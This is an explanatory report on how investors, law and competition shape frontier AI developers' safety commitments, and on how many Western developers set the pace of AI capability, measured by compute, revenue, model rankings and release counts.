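# Concentration among frontier AI developers and the influence of their investors on their commitments

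## The companies, their owners and the promises at issue

A handful of American companies train the most capable AI systems in the world. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Frontier developers have made promises about what they will build, release or allow. Most of them also depend on investors' money and on computing power (compute) owned by other companies, some of which are also their investors. If a developer promises to hold back a dangerous model, and doing so costs its investors billions of dollars, who can make it break the promise?

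In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Sharma (2026) imagines such a company deciding whether to delay a release. It has promised customers a delivery date and reserved the computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a revenue shortfall that quarter. Someone has to approve missing the revenue target, and Sharma asks whether that decision could stand if the chief executive objected. The answer depends a good deal on the company's legal form and the kind of promise it made.

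### The five developers, and those just outside

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. It now does business through a for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints that company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The press has reported that OpenAI is planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner.

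A group who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. A trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of its board. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

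Google DeepMind is Google's AI research arm and builds the Gemini models. Google bought the original DeepMind, a London startup, in 2014 and merged it with its own AI lab in 2023. Outsiders can invest in DeepMind only by buying shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Meta Superintelligence Labs is a division of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta created it in 2025 to combine its AI research and model-building in one organization. Meta funds the division from its advertising business.

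SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, which went public in June 2026.

Several other Western firms train large models but are not part of this group. Microsoft and Amazon build their own, but they matter more here as investors in other developers and as cloud providers, which rent out compute. Mistral, a French developer, has models some way behind the leaders. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are startups founded by former OpenAI leaders, and neither has yet released a model that competes with the best.

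Chinese developers are left out of the count for a different reason: they have other owners and answer to other company law and another state, so evidence about American boards and shareholders is of little use for understanding them. They still matter as a source of competitive pressure, though they are smaller and somewhat behind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a data collection from a research group that tracks the industry, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. On Epoch's index of cyber skills, the best model that anyone can download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

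### Shares, votes and directors

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder a claim on profits and a vote, though a company can also issue non-voting shares, which carry only the claim on profits. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, the group that oversees the company and hires and fires its chief executive.

Most large American corporations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives the board, rather than the shareholders, the power to manage the business or direct those who do. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, adds that some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent. Releasing an AI model is not one of these, so an investor who wants a model released cannot order it. The investor can try to change the board, go to court, or decline to put in more money.

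Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders, but these duties do not require a board to chase every available dollar. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, so the board of an ordinary company could delay a dangerous model on the grounds that a disaster would cost shareholders more than the delay. But the board cannot treat public safety as a goal unconnected to shareholders' interests. *Back to Basics* (2026), a lecture on Delaware law, cites the 2010 ruling in *eBay v. Newmark*, under which other interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". In that case, the founders of Craigslist wanted to protect its character as a community service against eBay, a minority shareholder, and the court struck down one of their main defences.

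The duty also covers only a narrow group. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit by a Meta shareholder who argued that Meta's directors should weigh the harm its business did to a typical investor's other holdings. *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss* (Laster, 2024) applied the standard view that directors serve their corporation's shareholders only as shareholders of that corporation. Since the duty excludes even those shareholders' losses on other investments, it also excludes losses to people who own no shares in the company.

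### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen a legal form meant to loosen this constraint, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter, the founding document it files with the state.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to explain the purpose of a public benefit corporation. Musk offered so much more than the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public square, Gadinis told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation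 could have weighed that concern against the price.

So the form permits directors to accept a loss but does much less to oblige them to. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few decisions fail that test, whether they favour safety or profit. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so someone whom a reckless release would harm cannot sue under this law. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can. If its shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%.

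Press estimates put Anthropic's value at its offering price at roughly $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake would be worth about $30 billion. Since the listing, the alternative threshold has allowed shareholders who together hold about 24,100 shares to bring the case. They would still face the same test, which is lenient towards the board, and their complaint could just as easily be that the board gave profit too little weight.

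The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued the public benefit. It need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it, and Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from an investment firm, points out that no outside body has to review it. Variant adds that shareholders can drop public-benefit status by a simple majority. On this evidence, the status protects a board that wants to keep a costly promise but does little to hold an unwilling board to it.

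### Why developers need other people's money

Investors' influence matters largely because developers cannot fund themselves from the start. OpenAI first tried to do without investors. In its early years it received $137 million in cash donations, plus credits and discounts from cloud providers, and its researchers believed that progress would come more from ideas than from large computers. They changed their minds as bigger training runs kept producing better models. OpenAI (2024) recalled that by 2019 it estimated it would need to raise on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to supply that much, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

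The 2019 estimate now looks modest. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarter's spending was well over half of the company's $17.0 billion revenue for the period. Developers rent much of their computing capacity because chips and data centres are extremely expensive and take years to build, and they often have to reserve it long in advance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion.

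A company must keep paying such bills while it holds a model back from release. Sharma therefore recommends that, before approving any launch, boards have the finance chief project the effects of a 90-day delay to find out whether using the safeguard would set off a financial crisis.

### Four kinds of commitment

Developers' promises differ greatly in how firmly they bind. It helps to sort them by who can change them and who can enforce them.

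Under its charter, Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Changing a charter ordinarily requires a proposal from the board and a majority of shareholder votes. Anthropic's co-founders jointly hold just over half the votes on general matters, so outside investors cannot form that majority without them. Enforcing the purpose is up to shareholders who meet the threshold for a suit, but it is so broad that they have little on which to base a claim.

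OpenAI's purpose, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is just as broad. Ebrahim, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026), objects that it does not mention safety, which makes it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. But OpenAI has a second enforcer in the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions before they let it restructure in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, says the most important is a requirement that directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) reads this as a requirement to ignore investors on such matters, which is far stronger than a duty to balance their interests against the mission. The requirement's scope is unclear because OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions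 it counts as "safety and security".

A **frontier safety policy** is a developer's published set of rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under it, Sharma reports, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The chief executive is therefore responsible for both revenue and risk. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already pose the risk.

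A company writes its own safety policy and can rewrite it. Outside enforcement is recent and partial. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves much of the content to them. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a model. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework to comply with the law, alongside an older and broader one. Not For Private Gain found that the new framework lacks the older one's promise to stop further development once a model reaches a critical level of capability. If that reading is right, the state cannot fine OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking its strictest promise.

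Some promises limit how customers may use a developer's models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has refused to allow the US government all lawful uses of its models, because those would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer sets such limits in its terms of service or in a contract and enforces them by cutting off access. It can also waive them, and the customer has no reason to object if it does. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract.

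In a letter published with the prospectus, Anthropic's founders promised to keep Claude free of advertising, arguing that ad revenue targets would create pressure to maximise engagement. Vonk (2026), a regular Claude user, cautions in the blog post *Anthropic goes public* that a prospectus is not a product promise. Investors can sue over a prospectus that was false when issued, but a sincere change of plan some years later does not make the original statement false, and users who dislike the change can do little except leave. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto had no legal force, and critics say the company abandoned it.

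The same letter keeps open the option of moving more slowly for the sake of safety, even if that puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. This wording gives investors notice of possible delays but does not commit Anthropic to any.

A voluntary promise can also gain some legal force later. In its 2018 Charter (a statement of principles, not its corporate charter), OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful and well-intentioned project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. The pledge was voluntary for years, but the company's agreements with the two attorneys general now require it to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it carries out its mission. This gives the attorneys general some standing to ask about the pledge.

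### Investors, competitors and governments

"Commercial pressure", which observers tend to blame when a developer weakens a promise, covers forces that work through different channels and call for different remedies.

Investors can vote, sue or refuse to fund the next round, and refusing is often the most powerful of the three. OpenAI once capped the profits its investors could earn. When it explained why it wanted to drop the cap, it wrote that investors were willing to back it but "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity". The investors did not have to win a vote to have this influence. Founders and employees usually own shares too, so the people who decide on a release may lose money when the share price falls, even if no outside investor contacts them.

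Competitors have no rights over a developer, but they take its customers and staff. Their presence also supports the argument that holding back achieves nothing if someone less careful will release the same thing next month. A nonprofit with no shareholders would face the same argument. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, wondered in the ABC News report whether American developers would rethink some of their guardrails as Chinese models with fewer guardrails gain ground. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

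Governments can press companies to tighten or loosen their commitments by legislating, investigating, and buying or refusing to buy. The attorneys general made OpenAI's safety promises stricter. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he was ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not relax its limits on use. That demand came from the government, although Anthropic's shareholders had an obvious financial interest in how the dispute ended.

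A company that issues non-voting shares, or hands its board to a trust, protects itself against pressure from investors but not from customers or rivals. In practice, these pressures are rarely separate. In Sharma's hypothetical launch delay, investors would complain about the missed quarterly target, but the company would miss it partly because customers tired of waiting could buy from a rival.

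## How many Western developers set the pace

A pace-setter is a developer whose slowdown would delay when anyone first reaches the next level of AI capability. Judging by their best public models, three Western developers were pace-setters as a group in early December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The count depends mainly on what is measured. Sales figures point to two developers, estimates of compute to five, and model releases to about twenty.

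### Compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five developers used in December 2025. The estimates cover research, training and serving customers, on both owned and rented chips. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
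|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 0.284 | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 0.258 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 0.194 | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 0.163 | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 1 | 0.222 |

The last column is used to calculate the concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, and squaring gives large firms extra weight. Four equal firms have shares of 0.25 each, so their index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same index. In this example it is four. The five developers have an index of 0.222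 and an effective number of about 4.5, so they are only slightly more concentrated than five equal firms would be.

Errors in the estimates would not change the effective number much. It would still be about 3.6 if OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both at the top of their ranges and the other three were at the bottom of theirs.

OpenAI's figure is among the firmer ones. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into a chip count using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result.

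Anthropic's figure has a weaker basis, mainly a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, or three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap. Even if Anthropic had only 42% of OpenAI's compute, the effective number would be no lower than 4.3.

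The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips among AI labs, advertising systems and cloud customers.

Compute is an imperfect guide to pace. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve customers, which does not directly improve its next model. The estimates are also a year old. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Anthropic has moved to secure more capacity. SpaceX now rents some of its chips to Anthropic and Google, two of SpaceXAI's competitors.

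### Revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than any other company that specialises in building models. Such companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to a regulatory filing covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

Press reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. In late September, Axios reported that its annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). Nine days later the Financial Times put it close to $50 billion, and technology shares fell. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an anonymous source who explained that the higher figure, given as $68 billion in earlier reports, included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners to make it comparable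 with Anthropic's, while the lower one was net revenue. The net figure was still $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

Both figures can therefore be right, and which one to use depends on the comparison. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the provider's share as a cost, so its $81 billion should be compared with OpenAI's $70 billion. A comparison with the $50 billion would require subtracting the cloud providers' share, which was about 8% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If that proportion has held, about $75 billion would remain.

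On the gross figures, Anthropic has 0.54 of the pair's revenue and OpenAI has 0.46. The squares of these shares add up to 0.503, and the inverse of that sum gives 1.99 effective developers. On the net figures, the shares are 0.60 and 0.40, which gives 1.92. The discrepancy of about $20 billion therefore makes almost no difference to the count. But a calculation with two companies can never give more than two, so the count depends mainly on which other developers are included.

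Including the smaller specialists would make little difference. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Mistral, and xAI before SpaceX acquired it, at under $1 billion a year each. Google's absence is a much bigger problem. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) points out that Google bundles much of its AI for businesses into its office software and cloud service, so the money does not show up as spending on models. Google Cloud also rents chips to Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so using its total AI income to measure Gemini's sales would count some of Anthropic's business as Google's.

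Meta presents a different difficulty, since no invoice shows how much of an ad sale it owes to a language model.

Leaving out Google could make the effective number of developers too low. If Google earned, hypothetically, $20 billion a year from its models, the number based on gross figures would rise from two to about 2.5. If it earned $70 billion, as much as OpenAI, the number would be three.

Revenue mostly reflects what customers think of models that developers have already built. It also affects the pace of later models because it pays for compute. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI.

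### Capability

Two indexes combine many tests into a single score for each model. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are tied at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The other index comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which in November ranked Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

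The order of the leading developers changes quickly. On September 4, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta, which had recently rejoined the leading group, third among developers, followed by SpaceXAI, the Chinese firms Moonshot and Z.ai, and then Google. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the same index, although only selected users had access to it. Neon followed on November 18 with a slightly higher score, but by then Anthropic and OpenAI had moved ahead again.

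These dates give an estimate of Google's lag, measured as the time since a rival first passed the level of Google's best current model. On October 28, no rival's public model was ahead of Carbon, and Neon is slightly better than Carbon, so in early December Google was less than six weeks behind on this index. By the same reasoning, OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic, which released Fable 5.2 on November 9. On Epoch's index, OpenAI was not behind.

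The evidence for Meta and SpaceXAI is thinner. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests AI agents on investigating a client's records and preparing tax work. Meta's newer model, Muse Wonder 1.0, passed 6% of attempts, and SpaceXAI's, Grok 4.7, passed 5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. Fable 5.1 was already available in early September, so on this test Meta and SpaceXAI trail Anthropic by at least three months. They also do slightly better than the model OpenAI was offering in September. One tax test is weak evidence about general ability, and differences of a point or so may be noise.

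Over a longer period, lags have varied widely. Between mid-2024 and February 2026, Google ranged from slightly ahead of the trend in the best scores on Epoch's index to about seven months behind it. xAI was between one month and almost a year behind, and Meta between five months and more than nineteen. Today's leaders have also trailed the trend, OpenAI by nearly six months at one point and Anthropic by about seven.

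Lags calculated from the two-year trend in Epoch's index will tend to look too long. The best score rose by about 14 points a year in the two years to September 2026, so a five-point gap would equal a little over four months. But GPT-6 Astra, which scores 169, five points below the current leaders, came out only about two months before them.

### The removal test

A developer's promise to slow down affects the frontier only if no rival would reach the same capabilities just as soon. The removal test estimates how much later the next level of capability would arrive if one developer stopped work for six months. If its rivals carry on at the same speed, the delay can be no longer than the developer's lead over its closest rival.

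Suppose OpenAI would reach a new level of capability on January 1 and Anthropic would reach it on February 1. If OpenAI stops for six months, the level is reached only one month late, because Anthropic still gets there on February 1. If both companies would get there on January 1, either one could stop for six months, or permanently, without causing any delay. A developer that is not in the lead also delays nothing by stopping.

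Under a strict reading of the test, neither of two tied developers is a pace-setter alone, even though the pace depends on what the two of them do. It makes more sense to apply the test to groups. If several leaders stop together, the delay can be as long as their lead over the best developer that keeps going.

According to public rankings, a joint halt by Anthropic and OpenAI would delay the frontier by less than six weeks, because Google is that close behind. If Google also halted, the leading Western developers would be Meta and SpaceXAI, which seem to be at least a few months behind Anthropic. Leaving Chinese developers aside, three is therefore the smallest number of Western developers whose joint halt might delay the frontier by more than a few weeks.

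The assumption that rivals carry on at the same speed could be wrong in either direction. Customers, researchers and rented chips might move to the companies still working, which would speed them up and shorten the delay. But followers also learn from what a leader releases and might slow down without it, which could make the delay longer than the lead.

A current lead is also only a rough guide to who will reach the next level first. In early September, the test would have placed Google well outside the leading group, but eight weeks later Google had the highest-scoring model.

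### Who counts two, three, four or five

Parekh counts two pace-setters, Anthropic and OpenAI, and calls the frontier a two-horse race, citing their tied scores, similar valuations and comparable revenue. This fairly describes the two largest specialist companies, but Parekh compares only those two, and Google was too close to them in November to leave out of the count.

Pejic, writing in Fortune, also sees a race between two companies but names Anthropic and Google. Pejic writes that three companies dominated until recently, but OpenAI has lost its place because Anthropic's listing made it harder for OpenAI to list. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion. OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounting differs. Pejic expects that investors would now value OpenAI below its last private target of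 $1.25 trillion, which would leave it with comparatively little cash for data centres.

This forecast is about money and may come true, but OpenAI's newest model ties for first place on Epoch's index, so the company is still in the leading group. Pejic's earlier count of three fits the November rankings better.

The September ranking by Artificial Analysis, which covered the cost of each task as well as the score, gives a count of four. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai each had a model that no competitor could beat on score without charging more. That is useful to a buyer, but Z.ai is Chinese, and a cheap model can qualify without advancing the frontier.

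Epoch AI counts five developers, which it describes as representing the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. Five is the right count of Western developers with enough compute to compete for the lead, but that is a different question from how many set the pace. The five include Meta and SpaceXAI even in months when their models trail, since either could use its chips to catch up.

### Why counting releases gives about twenty

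*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper with data as of July 2026, concludes that the model market is fragmented. Measured by releases of frontier models, the concentration index for developers was about 490 in 2025 on its 10,000-point version, which gives an effective number of about twenty developers (10,000 divided by 490). American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

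The figure is so low because every release counts once, whether it is the best model available or one that few people use. The 2025 sample contains 164 models. If twenty organisations had each released eight of them, the index would be 500, even if two of the twenty had built every model that set a record. The index measures how many organisations can produce a large model, which is much easier than producing the best one.

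Akimitsu also calculates an index of 1,149, or nearly nine effective developers, from usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many suppliers. The largest supplier had 19% of the activity. Akimitsu cautions that this is a snapshot of a single platform. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

On the same scale, the five developers' compute gives an index of about 2,220, above the threshold for high concentration. This calculation is also biased, because it leaves out all other developers. If many small developers together held just a tenth of all compute, the index would drop to about 1,800. Whether model development counts as highly concentrated therefore depends on the measure and on which developers the market includes.

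### Unreleased and Chinese models

Public rankings omit models that developers have not released. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a chart of the company's models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. By Parekh's reading of the chart, GPT-6 Astra is at about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.76 and an unreleased internal model at 0.73. The gap between the internal model and GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore larger than the gap between the two Astra models, which came out roughly two months apart. OpenAI's internal models may well be two months or more ahead of its released ones.

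This does not show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic. Parekh notes that insiders at both companies fear what their unreleased models can do. Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across companies because each uses its own test data. If the two have similar models in-house, the public tie is real and a pause by one would not delay the frontier. If one has a private lead of three months, its pause could delay the frontier by up to three months, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons will also look further behind than it is.

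Chinese developers limit what even a joint Western pause could achieve. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Claude Fable 5. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter that month, but heavy use of cheap models doesn't show that their developers set the pace.

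The Chinese models' distance from the frontier matters more here than their popularity. Epoch AI found that they lag by six or seven months in cyber skills, so a halt by every Western developer could delay the next level of those skills by about that long. The July scores suggest a smaller gap in general ability. Both estimates assume that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed without new Western models to learn from.

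## Why the number is small and what could change it

Few companies compete at the frontier because a developer must pay most of the cost of a new model before it earns anything. That cost has risen so fast that only companies with very large revenues, or with owners willing to bear years of losses, can keep up. Cheaper computing, better algorithms and free models help other developers, but so far they have mostly helped them reach levels that the leaders have already passed.

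### Fixed costs and the size of the market

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economics paper on the structure of the AI market, divides the cost of a model into three parts. Training the model is a large fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many people use it. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost. Running it for one more user is comparatively cheap.

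Suppose a developer spends $12 billion to build a model and then $40 a year on computing for each subscriber. With 10 million subscribers, its average cost is $1,240 per subscriber. With 100 million, it is $160. At a price of $240 a year, the larger developer makes $80 on every subscriber and the smaller one loses $1,000.

The same numbers determine how many developers a market can support. Each subscriber who pays $240 a year contributes $200 towards the fixed cost, so a developer needs 60 million subscribers to break even, and a market of 300 million has room for five developers. If the cost of a competitive model triples to $36 billion, each developer needs 180 million subscribers and there is room for only one. If the market triples as well, there is room for five again. A price war also reduces the number of developers. At $100 a year and the original fixed cost, a developer needs 200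 million subscribers, so a market of 300 million has room for only one.

In Korinek and Vipra's account, the number of frontier developers depends on whether costs or demand grow faster, which they could not predict. Spending on compute for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year, which pushed the market towards monopoly, but better models also attract more customers.

At Anthropic, demand has grown faster than spending on compute. Its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to nine times that by the end of October, while its quarterly spending on compute roughly tripled between the first quarter and the third. But this growth has not made room for many more developers. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), an essay on the value of AI companies, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now take 86% of companies' spending on AI, up from 67% a year ago.

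Profit margins have changed too. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra cited observers who thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Nicolas puts Anthropic's 2026 gross margin at 65% to 85%, depending on how one counts payments to cloud partners and the cost of serving free users. So 65 to 85 cents of each dollar of revenue can go towards the next model.

### What keeps the leaders ahead

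The leading developers order chips and power in advance, which leaves less for everyone else. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with both Amazon and Google in April 2026 alone. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in the hourly price of renting AI chips in early 2026. Newcomers have to pay that higher price without the leaders' revenue.

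Lenders also favour companies with customers. In October 2026, yields on some bonds of CoreWeave, a heavily indebted cloud provider, rose above 15%. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), an industry analyst's newsletter, observes that lenders would still finance data centres if a creditworthy customer had signed up for the capacity. Anthropic or OpenAI can be that customer more easily than a startup can. More money doesn't always get a data centre running sooner, though. One planned near London may not get a grid connection until the 2030s.

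Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce because the skills take years to acquire. They tend to prefer employers with plenty of compute and good colleagues, so Korinek and Vipra expect newcomers will have to pay them more to switch. Newcomers then have higher costs for both salaries and chips.

AI may widen the lead. A developer with better internal models can write code and run experiments faster, and so build the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and warn that it could eventually produce a monopoly, unless further progress becomes harder too quickly. AI was already writing more than a quarter of Google's new code in late 2024. But the advantage depends on keeping the best model private, since rivals can use a released model for their own research.

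Customers' experience with a developer's model gives that developer weaker protection from rivals. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market in which a business learns to adapt one developer's model and would lose part of that knowledge by switching. In that market, the learning helps the established developer keep the customer, but less so when the knowledge carries over to rival models. Some products now make switching easy. For example, Google's new agent for office work chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job.

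### What helps others catch up

Nicolas cites estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls roughly tenfold a year. A million tokens (pieces of text) from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. Models just below the frontier can also be very cheap. Meta's small model Muse Ember scores within eight points of the company's flagship, Muse Wonder, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). But lower prices for existing capabilities don't make more capable models cheap to develop.

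Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for training. If better methods halved the requirement every year, a model that cost $12 billion today would cost a follower $3 billion in two years. But the leaders can use the same methods with larger budgets, and they no longer share their methods freely. Korinek and Vipra note that most AI labs published their findings quite openly until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A follower must now rediscover many of the methods or hire someone who knows them.

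Followers can also imitate leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. It requires access to the stronger model, so it works better on released models than on those a leader keeps to itself.

Open-weight models help followers most, because followers can build on them directly. In 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI figures that Nicolas cites. Open models accounted for about 70% of paid tokens on OpenRouter in October, but closed models took 72% of the spending. A closed model's tokens cost 6.2 times as much as an open one's, up from 4.3 times in January. Nicolas attributes the premium to how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI release new models, typically every eight weeks, before open models have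 matched the last one.

The gap may also be larger than older tests suggested. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, basing most of the score on tests that were private or had hidden answers, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from three points to twelve. That model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not yet have its weights available, and the best models people could download were 26 points behind the leader. The jump came from the change of tests, so it does not mean that open models got worse.

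Patience argues that open models limit what everyone else can charge, even without winning much of the market. If so, they could either raise or lower the number of frontier developers. They let more companies offer good AI, but at lower prices a developer needs more customers to recover the cost of a frontier model. The growing premium suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have escaped this pressure so far. A developer a few months behind them offers much less that customers would pay extra for.

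### Meta's return

Meta is the best recent test of whether a company that has fallen behind can return to the frontier by spending money. Korinek and Vipra point out that giving away its Llama models did not threaten Meta's advertising income. In late 2024, Meta still ranked among the top ten developers on a popular leaderboard. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta did not introduce its next main model family, Muse Spark, until a year later.

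Meta's launch announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), dates the company's "ground-up overhaul" to about August 2025. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered researchers enormous pay packages, hand-delivered soup to some of them and promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

Meta's capital spending was $72 billion in 2025 (Meta, 2026). By October 2026, it planned to spend $135–145 billion that year, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). These totals also cover the systems that choose posts and advertisements, so returning to frontier development cost less than the full amount. The spending was heavy even for Meta, which took in $196 billion from advertising in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $2.1 billion.

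Meta also had to commit the money before it knew whether the overhaul had worked. In *Muse Wonder*, on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend something like $100 billion or $200 billion when "we haven't seen the models yet". Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to Witman (2026) in *A 44-minute call and a memo*.

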